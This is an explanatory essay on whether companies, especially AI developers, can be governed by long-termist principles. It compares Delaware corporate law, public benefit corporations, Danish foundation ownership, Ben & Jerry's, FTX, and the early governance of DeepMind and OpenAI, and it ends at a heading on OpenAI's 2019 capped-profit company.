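# Can companies be run on long-termist principles instead of ordinary governance?

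## The question, and what "working" would mean

Under long-termist corporate governance, the people with final authority over a company serve a long-run purpose, usually the safety or flourishing of humanity, and answer to something other than its shareholders. Under ordinary governance, shareholders elect a board, the board appoints the chief executive, and the directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Since the mid-2010s, several AI developers have departed from that model because their founders feared their own technology could cause a catastrophe. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints the board of the business. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors.

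Whether companies should be run on long-termist principles became a public question in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent backer of the effective altruism movement, now questioned the merits of running companies on that philosophy. He warned against relying on such governance to work as intended, which leaves open what "working" would mean. It could mean that a governance scheme survives crises or that it changes the company's decisions, and a scheme could do one without the other.

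### The ideas behind the schemes

Long-termism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The argument rests mostly on the number of future people. If humanity lasts, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and if those lives count as much as present ones, whatever affects them matters a great deal. Long-termists are concerned with strangers centuries from now, which goes well beyond the ordinary planning of, say, a pension fund that looks forty years ahead for its own members.

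An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent worldwide tyranny might be one, even if it killed few people.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, with roots in Oxford and Silicon Valley, whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. They rely on expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives is worth as much as saving a thousand lives for certain. The movement first focused mostly on global poverty and animal welfare, as Semafor recounts, and worry about an AI catastrophe later became central. Someone can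 hold any one of these views without the others, and the economic case for unusual governance doesn't depend on any of them.

### How ordinary governance works

About 68 percent of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Anthropic is too, so Delaware's rules are the natural starting point. Under the Delaware General Corporation Law's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provisions, shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and by default the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority.

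The board then runs the business or directs those who do. In practice it picks the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Shareholders cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves, but they can remove the directors. The Delaware General Corporation Law's *Directors and Officers* provisions let holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, the default is that shareholders need cause. An owner of 51 percent who has lost faith in the chief executive can therefore replace the board, and the new board can fire the chief executive.

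Directors also owe fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care that come with managing someone else's property. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, quote the Delaware standard that directors must seek to "maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term" for its stockholders. Directors may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. Ordinary governance therefore already allows a company to spend fifteen years on a drug that may fail, but it differs from long-termism in whose future it counts.

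In practice the duty is looser than it sounds. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave a decision alone if informed directors without a conflict of interest could rationally have thought it good for shareholders. A board can therefore justify delaying a dangerous product by citing the risk of lawsuits and lost reputation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that a board may reduce harm to outsiders but doesn't have to, though it concedes that recent judicial wording has cast some doubt on whether it may. So the law seldom forces a board to be reckless. The pressure comes more from elections, the threat of removal, shareholder suits and pay in company stock. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out, all of these push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests.

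### Why shareholders and society can want different things

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Pollution is the textbook case, since a factory owner who switches to a cheaper, dirtier process keeps all of the savings but breathes only a little of the smoke. Anthropic argues that customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain with a company over price and terms, whereas the general public has no contract with it and no way to charge for the risk it bears.

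Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion can launch a powerful new system now or keep testing it. The figures here are invented. If the launch goes well, the company gains $20 billion in value and its customers get benefits worth $30 billion. But the system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else.

| | Launch goes well (99%) | Catastrophe (1%) | Expected result |
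|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$20 billion | −$100 billion | +$18.8 billion |
| Everyone else | +$30 billion | −$10,000 billion | −$70.3 billion |
| Society as a whole | +$50 billion | −$10,100 billion | −$51.5 billion |

A board loyal to its shareholders would launch. Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so they bear about 1 percent of the harm. Suing the company afterwards would not help much, since it could pay out only what it had. The launch is worthwhile for shareholders as long as the chance of catastrophe is below one in six, but for society only if it is below about one in 200. If the chance is between those two figures, an ordinary board that is honest and careful will make the wrong choice for the world.

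In the table, the interests of shareholders and society conflict even without counting losses to future generations. A long-termist would add those losses to the catastrophe column. For an event that ended humanity, they would far exceed the $10,000 billion, so the tolerable probability would shrink towards zero.

Many modern investors own a slice of every large company, which might give them a reason to solve the problem themselves. If half of the damage in the example fell on other listed firms, investors who held the whole market would expect to lose $50 billion elsewhere for the $18.8 billion they gained. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued on this reasoning, arguing that Meta's directors owed their duties to stockholders as diversified investors and so had to consider the economy as a whole. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware judge, Laster, held that directors owe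 their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, regardless of what else those stockholders own. He added that founders who find McRitchie's argument convincing can write different duties into the company's charter.

The example supports a change in governance only under further assumptions. Governments usually address externalities with regulation and taxes, and if the law were adequate, the company's internal arrangements would matter much less. Anthropic justifies its own scheme partly by saying that the law has not yet caught up with AI. Competition is a harder problem, because if a rival would launch an equally dangerous system a month later, waiting gives the rival the profit and leaves the risk much the same. Someone also has to estimate the 1 percent risk, and guardians who mistake a risk of one in 10,000 for one in 100 would block a launch worth nearly $50 billion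 to society.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

Since 2013, Delaware has offered a ready-made alternative to ordinary corporate governance, the public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware General Corporation Law's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require a PBC to name at least one public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's charter, for example, commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A PBC is still a for-profit corporation, as University of Texas law professor Dammann told Engadget. It can pay profits to its shareholders, which a nonprofit cannot do.

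At least every two years, the board must give stockholders a statement on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment. The board chooses the objectives and standards itself. It doesn't have to publish the statement or use an outside certifier unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

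Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty. To sue, plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, the threshold is a $2 billion holding. Once the company lists, it falls to $2 million. A member of the public who fears the company's product has no claim, because directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries of the public benefit.

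Shareholders who do qualify to sue face a standard that is lenient toward directors. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If the director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance interests properly also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says it does.

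The first Delaware ruling on these duties came only on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a PBC running short of cash, had accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that would raise their combined holding from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued the committee of independent directors that approved the deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule does not bind PBC directors, who must balance all three interests even in a sale, and he dismissed the claims under the lenient standard. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a disinterested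 and informed PBC board should have significant protection and flexibility. (Simmerman also helped design Anthropic's trust.) The case was easy in some respects, because the plaintiffs conceded that the committee was independent and complained only about money. Cook left open whether courts might examine the reasonableness of the balancing more closely in a future sale.

The PBC form permits a board to put the mission first but hardly requires it to. A PBC board that gives up billions to delay a launch has good protection against shareholders who wanted the money, but a board that launches anyway after a well-documented discussion of the risks has the same protection. Shareholders also still elect and remove the directors. Anthropic said it went further because the form gave its board legal latitude but made the directors accountable only to stockholders.

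### Separating votes from ownership

A company can use share classes to change who elects its directors. The *Stock and Dividends* provisions of the Delaware General Corporation Law let a company issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, and with whatever economic rights its charter sets out. The charter may also give one class the right to elect some of the directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.

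Founders have used this freedom for years to keep control while selling most of the company. At Meta, insiders hold shares with ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes with 13.6 percent of the equity, according to the facts Laster recites. Zuckerberg still gains and loses with the share price. A long-termist scheme can separate votes from profits completely, with a class of shares that elects directors but has no claim on profits, like the shares Anthropic's trust holds. This conflicts with the settled assumption in Delaware law that directors with their own money in the company make better stewards. Guardians without a stake have no financial reason to approve a dangerous launch, but they also lose no money if they wreck the business by mistake.

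### Four tests

A scheme of this kind can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask four things separately.

1. Does it hold under pressure? It passes if the guardians make a decision that investors, staff or founders bitterly oppose and both the decision and the guardians' powers survive. It fails if the other side can reverse the decision or strip the powers as soon as the guardians use them.
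2. Does it change costly decisions? It passes if the company gives up serious money or time that an ordinary board in the same position would have kept. Sacrifices that were good business anyway do not count.
3. Can the company still raise the capital it needs? It passes if investors fund the company on a scale that keeps it competitive and leave the scheme in place. It fails if the company has to dismantle the scheme to get the money.
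4. Can anyone correct the guardians when they err? It passes if there is a lawful and usable way to overrule or replace guardians who are foolish, captured or self-interested, and fails if they answer to nobody.

The second test is the hardest to apply from outside because it requires guessing what an ordinary board would have done. Guardians may also influence a company without ever voting, if executives drop plans they expect the guardians to reject.

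The first and fourth conflict, because any way to correct bad guardians is also a way to remove good ones. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty when it introduced its trust. It wanted an arrangement that could resist attempts to get around it, but it also doubted that it would get the design right on the first try. It therefore let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, calls that provision a "kill switch" and explains it as a response to the danger that installing such guardians poses to a company.

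## Earlier evidence: foundation-owned companies, and FTX

Companies whose controllers have no claim on the profits are much older than the AI industry. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and six years later it took control of his brewery. Carlsberg, Bosch, Rolex, Tata and Ikea are all foundation-owned companies, which means that each is controlled by a foundation or trust that has no owners of its own. Thomsen (2026), in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, a Danish review of the research, estimates that there are very roughly 4,300 foundation-owned companies worldwide, or 0.002 percent of all companies. In Denmark, foundation-owned companies carry out more than 30 percent of business research and development and make up over half the value of the stock market.

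Foundation ownership is rare because a founder usually has to give away most of their fortune to set it up. Heavy taxes on private wealth once made that gift cheaper in Denmark and Sweden. In the United States, a 1969 tax law effectively stopped private foundations from owning more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares, as Hansmann and Thomsen explain in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey is one of the few such owners left.

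### How a foundation controls a company

A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no shareholders or members, owns all of an investment company called Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings has 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77.3 percent of the votes, because it owns all the A shares, which carry ten votes each. Outside investors trade B shares, which carry one vote each, on the stock exchange.

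Novo Nordisk's shareholders receive dividends in proportion to their shares, not their votes. Of every 100 kroner the company pays out, about 28 go to Novo Holdings and 72 to outside investors, who together have less than a quarter of the votes. The foundation can spend its part on grants or keep it to buy more stock when the company raises money. Danish law doesn't require foundations to give away a minimum amount. The largest Danish foundations gave away about 20 billion kroner in 2024, according to Thomsen, or roughly 1 percent of their assets.

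The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* put the business first among its purposes. The foundation must provide "a stable basis" for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis. It must also support medical research, diabetes care in hospitals, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The board may never sell its shares in Novo Holdings, and it must block any sale of the A shares. However, if the board decides that a company needs to issue new stock or merge to stay internationally competitive, it can give up control with a two-thirds vote and the consent of the Danish foundation authority. This exception matters for the third of the four tests, whether a company can still raise capital.

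The foundation's directors choose their own successors, also by a two-thirds vote. They serve one-year terms and can stand again until they turn 75. Employees also elect some board members, who have no say in nominating the others. Only a unanimous board can change the foundation's purposes. At Carlsberg, by contrast, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the foundation's board, so an outside body can bring in new people.

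On paper, the Danish model does poorly on the fourth test, whether anyone can correct the guardians, because outsiders can do little if a self-electing board goes wrong. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, Danish regulators check that boards follow the law and the charter but have no power over business decisions. They can replace a board only for gross violations, which don't include bad management. Private parties generally can't sue over bad management either.

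In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's board proposed adding a few new skills while keeping some continuity, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company, wanted a more extensive change. BioSpace reported that the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors agreed to step down. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, was to replace Lund. His appointment broke two of the foundation's principles, which called for an independent chair and allowed people to serve only on adjacent boards in the group's hierarchy. The foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions* records that its board granted itself exceptions to both. The foundation was able to overrule the company's directors, but the dispute was about who should lead a business recovery, not whether to put the mission ahead of profit, and nobody outside the foundation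 could hold it to its principles.

### What the research found

Standard economic theory, like Delaware law, assumes that people run a company better when they have their own money in it, so it predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly. A foundation's directors also receive fixed fees and face no threat of a takeover. Hansmann and Thomsen add that foundation directors are 64 years old on average, so few of them are trying to impress a future employer.

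Foundation-owned companies still do well. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, compared the 300 largest Danish companies over 1982–1992 and found that foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than those with personal or dispersed owners. Most later studies have found them about as profitable as comparable companies, although the German results are more mixed. The literature is small, and Thomsen wrote his favourable 2026 review for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary. He recommends treating the research with caution.

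Hansmann, a Yale law professor, and Thomsen tried to explain the result by comparing foundations with one another. They studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies over 2003–2008 and measured "managerial distance", the degree to which a foundation stands apart from its company. A foundation scores high if it has separate directors and its own offices, controls several companies, has a charitable purpose, and shares ownership with outside investors, especially through a stock exchange listing. Companies with more distant foundations performed better economically. Hansmann and Thomsen think this is because distant directors see the company roughly as a profit-seeking owner would, even though they own nothing. By that measure, Novo moved in the wrong direction when it let one man chair both the foundation and the company.

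Their finding shows that directors without a stake can run a business well, which addresses one worry about guardians. But the companies seem to do best when the guardians behave like ordinary owners, so the Danish record is hard to use as an argument for mission-driven control.

The fullest study of time horizons is *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018). They followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other limited companies, leaving out financial firms and very small ones. They used "long-termism" to mean only a company's planning horizon.

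| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Share of those alive at age 30 that were gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Long-termism index (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Foundation-owned companies have larger equity cushions than other companies, which makes them less dependent on lenders and better able to survive a bad year. The gap was still 11 percentage points after Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for size, industry and profitability. Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often, once the researchers allowed for their larger management teams. But departures rose more sharply after a loss than they did at other companies, so the foundations did not simply tolerate poor results. An index combining nine measures of investment, employment and financing barely differed between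 the two groups.

The dramatic survival figures are subject to selection bias. A founder typically hands a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, perhaps 30 years after starting it. Companies that failed in their third year never had the chance to become foundation-owned, but they lower the comparison group's survival rate. Counting only companies that reached age 30 removes this distortion, and the gap is still large. But it doesn't correct for the founder's choice, since someone with a fragile business or a plan to sell it is unlikely to give it to a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues accept that long-term thinking may lead to foundation ownership rather than the other way round, and they advise against making the model compulsory.

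Size also complicates the comparison, since the average foundation-owned company had 817 employees and the average other company had 38. When the researchers compared only large companies, those owned by foundations scored lower on the investment part of the index, although the data captured research spending poorly. Foundation-owned companies did not differ significantly from family firms in investment or in how often they closed or merged. Some of the apparent effect of foundation ownership may therefore come from having any committed owner.

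There is less evidence that foundations make their companies give up money for other people. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, matched listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size and industry over 2003–2020. The foundation-owned ones had higher environmental and social ratings and kept up their efforts during the financial crisis. But a good rating may cost little and even help sales. Thomsen's review also describes a study that used Denmark's 2002 parental leave reform as a natural experiment. Leave rose by 1.3 to 2 weeks more in foundation-owned companies than in similar family-owned ones. This is better evidence because the reform reached both groups at once, but a week or two of extra leave is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a profitable product.

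The clearest drawback of foundation ownership is slower growth. Foundations avoid issuing enough new shares to dilute their control, and Thomsen calls limited access to equity their most important weakness. A study he cites of companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland found slower growth in sales, though not in employment. Thomsen and colleagues think the form suits companies that can pay for most of their expansion from their own cash flow. An established drug maker or brewery can often do that, but a young AI developer can't, because it must spend billions on computing before it makes a profit.

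### Ben & Jerry's: a mission protected by contract

Novo's foundation holds most of the votes, but a company can also try to protect its mission by contract. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the founders insisted on an independent board with authority to protect the brand and its social mission, even though Unilever would own the shares. For two decades, this arrangement let a multinational own a brand known for its left-wing campaigns.

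In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its parent company, Unilever, got around the decision the next year by selling the brand and trademark rights there to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever to stop the sale, arguing that it violated the merger agreement (Fortune, 2022). The parties settled that December, and Zinger kept the business.

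The board went back to court in 2024. It accused Unilever of blocking the brand from expressing political views and of forcing out its chief executive and chair, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Unilever replied that it had acted within its contractual rights. In December 2025, while the case was still running, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9 percent stake.

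Within weeks, Magnum removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that would force out two more directors. It told another three to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge" or lose their seats, as Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reported. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

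The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which gives the company's money to nonprofits, won permission to join the lawsuit. It said Magnum had stopped its funding. Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its governance changes were in line with the merger agreement (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major portions of the suit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen, who is campaigning to free the brand from Magnum, said the issue was whether the brand would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

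The structure failed the first test. Ben & Jerry's independent directors could object to what the owner did, but they could enforce their objection only by suing, and the owner removed them while the case was still running. At Novo, nobody could remove the guardians without the guardians' own votes. Unilever and Magnum, however, would call the same events a correction. An owner that sells to customers of every political persuasion had to live with a position on the Middle East that it had not chosen. Fried calls this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", and it is the reason for the kill switch he describes in Anthropic's trust.

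### FTX: a vast mission and no controls

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the Bahamas-based cryptocurrency exchange FTX, professed effective altruism (EA), but his company had almost none of the governance arrangements described so far. He went into finance to "earn to give", the EA idea of making as much money as possible to donate it. In January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. Its charitable arm launched the Future Fund a month later to finance long-termist projects. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay because Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, take billions of dollars of customer deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

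John Ray, an insolvency specialist who had overseen the liquidation of Enron, became FTX's chief executive the day it filed for bankruptcy. Six days later, he wrote in a sworn declaration to the Delaware bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting, and FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts. Staff requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with personalised emojis. Bankman-Fried often communicated through apps that he had set to delete messages after a short time. The group had secretly exempted Alameda from parts of the system that automatically closed out other customers' losing trades.

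FTX therefore lacked even ordinary governance. Its investors put in almost $2 billion without securing a board that could question the founder. FTX also had no guardians with formal powers, so it was not a test of that form of long-termist governance. People have since argued about whether the founder's ideas helped to cause the fraud.

The critics start with risk-neutral reasoning, in which a person judges a bet only by its expected value, however widely the outcomes vary. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a hypothetical game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 percent. But the chance of surviving all ten is 0.51 to the tenth power,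 or about one in 840. Someone who runs a company this way will nearly always ruin it while believing that each bet was right.

Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, gave the critics more evidence when she testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit into that framework. Someone who judges actions only by how much good they do can see customers' deposits as idle money that would achieve more elsewhere. The danger is greater when the mission is to benefit all future people, because almost any theft looks small by comparison.

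Leading EA writers replied that the movement's own principles condemned what Bankman-Fried did. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had introduced him to earning to give, pointed to his own book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which warned that naive calculations in favour of doing harm are almost never correct in practice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the EA funder Open Philanthropy, had argued two months before the collapse, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), that the movement depended on its members' moderation. Expected-value reasoning also fails to justify the fraud once it includes the harm to customers and to every cause linked to FTX. Risk neutrality is reasonable for a small donor among thousands, but much less so for someone who supplies a large part of a field's money, because the first billion pays for the best projects and the next billion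 for weaker ones.

In reflections published in 2024, MacAskill added that the fraud did not look like the product of careful calculation. Ray's declaration supports him. Someone calculating how to benefit future generations would at least have kept track of the money, and would have had little reason to buy luxury property in the Bahamas. Many people who did not hold this philosophy have also taken customers' deposits to cover trading losses.

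Both sides have a point, and we cannot tell from the evidence how much the philosophy mattered. Bankman-Fried's stated views were consistent with his appetite for risk but not with his bookkeeping. The EA reply is weaker as a defence of the movement's oversight, because a warning in a book cannot stop a payment, and *Time* reported in 2023 that former Alameda colleagues had warned EA leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. An independent board, a competent finance department and a serious auditor could have caught the missing deposits without taking any view on his ethics.

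The FTX group's investments included $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, for a nonvoting stake of about 8 percent. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. Because the shares carried no votes, neither Bankman-Fried nor the estate had a say in how Anthropic was run, and its governance survived the disgrace of one of its largest investors.

The Danish foundations have firm structures and modest missions. Their deeds require them to keep a drug maker or a brewery healthy and give away some of the proceeds, so they seldom have to choose between the company's interests and the world's. FTX's mission was so ambitious that it could be used to excuse nearly anything, and the company had no structure to restrain the man who interpreted it. The founders of the AI developers wanted a mission as ambitious as FTX's and guardians as secure in their control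 as Novo's, in companies that would need far more outside money than a Danish foundation would normally accept.

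## The first attempts in AI: DeepMind and OpenAI, 2014 to 2022

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the deal, and Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* described an ethics board as a condition of the sale.

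Hassabis was in a good position to set conditions. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for the *Economist*'s magazine *1843*, DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. Facebook also wanted to buy it. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind both and let it stay independent.

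### What DeepMind asked for

A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind created, and prevented Google from taking over the intellectual property on its own. Another source said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. If these accounts are right, the board had much more power than an advisory committee, because it could have denied Google control of its own subsidiary's most valuable invention.

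But the power applied only to a technology that did not exist yet. As Hodson describes the agreement, the Ethics Board had no say over DeepMind's budget, its ordinary products or the choice of its chief executive. Because the founders sat on the board, it did more to protect DeepMind from Google than to protect the public from any harm DeepMind might do. Outsiders could not judge the board's work because DeepMind would not name its members. The Guardian asked repeatedly and got one answer on the record. In January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and its discussions were confidential.

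The agreement did not cover DeepMind's health division, which Suleyman set up in 2016 to build an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the app used sensitive records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director and resigned in December 2017, worried that the panel was only for show. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Suleyman had scoffed at the request, but DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought it provided more radical oversight than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak in public.

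In November 2018 Google absorbed the division into its own health business, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's products or services. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent and that everyone had agreed on the merger. The review panel was free to speak but had no power to stop the reorganisation.

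The founders also negotiated with Google for years over a firmer arrangement, a separate legal status for DeepMind. One of their proposals was the kind of structure nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Without shareholders, DeepMind could have chosen its own directors, who would have controlled everything it did, including its health work. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in April.

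Google could refuse because it already owned all of DeepMind. A subsidiary cannot separate from its parent without the parent's agreement, and Google had little reason to give away a research laboratory it had bought and financed. DeepMind couldn't easily have supported itself. In 2017 it charged other companies in the Google group £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. The founders had their best bargaining position before the sale, when they could still have turned Google down. Afterwards their leverage came from the loyalty of their researchers, who might have left with Hassabis, and from the good publicity that DeepMind's discoveries brought to Google.

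That informal leverage won DeepMind considerable practical freedom, but it depended on Hassabis. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive and became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, reports directly to Google's chief executive. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the separation from Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

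### OpenAI begins as a nonprofit

Hassabis had hoped to manage the dangers of AGI by gathering the best developers into one team. In 2015 he invited Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. According to a passage quoted in a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard. That December, Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers announced a rival laboratory, OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Musk distrusted Google partly because Larry Page, one of its founders, thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

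Hassabis had called the meeting to make AI safer, but it helped to end his hope of a single project. It also gave DeepMind a rival, which made it harder for DeepMind to be cautious.

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and whose directors may not take a share of its earnings. In their launch announcement, they reasoned that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate better on benefiting people. The directors chose their own successors, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's do. But an American charity also answers to a state attorney general, who can go to court to make it keep to its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later relied on this power. It quoted articles of incorporation under which OpenAI exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not for "the private gain of any person".

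The arrangement's obvious weakness was money. Donors pledged $1 billion at the launch but ultimately gave the nonprofit only about $130 million, less than Google could put into DeepMind in a single year.

### The Charter of 2018

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. According to TIME, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later chief executive of Anthropic, wrote most of it. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It commits OpenAI to using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or concentrate power unduly.

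OpenAI's Charter includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This reverses ordinary governance, which puts shareholders first, but it is weak as law. A fiduciary duty normally matters because the person owed it can sue the director, and humanity can't sue. An attorney general can enforce the purpose in a charity's articles, but a statement of principles on a website is much harder to enforce in court.

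The Charter's boldest promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. In effect, this was Hassabis's idea of a single team, except that OpenAI would decide which project to join and when.

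Such a promise would be hard to keep, because a company would have to give up its business just as it neared its goal. OpenAI could also easily avoid keeping it, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values, how close the rival was to success and whether the rival was ahead. Suppose OpenAI gave a rival a 60 percent chance of success within two years and itself 55 percent. The rival would pass the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could reasonably doubt that it would finish second. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and no outside body can declare that the promise applies. OpenAI has since published principles that omit the promise, although the Charter was still on its website in August 2026.

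But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how AGI changed society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. It also expected to need substantial resources. Someone who accepts both claims will find it hard ever to justify falling behind. Staying at the front soon cost more than donors would give.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

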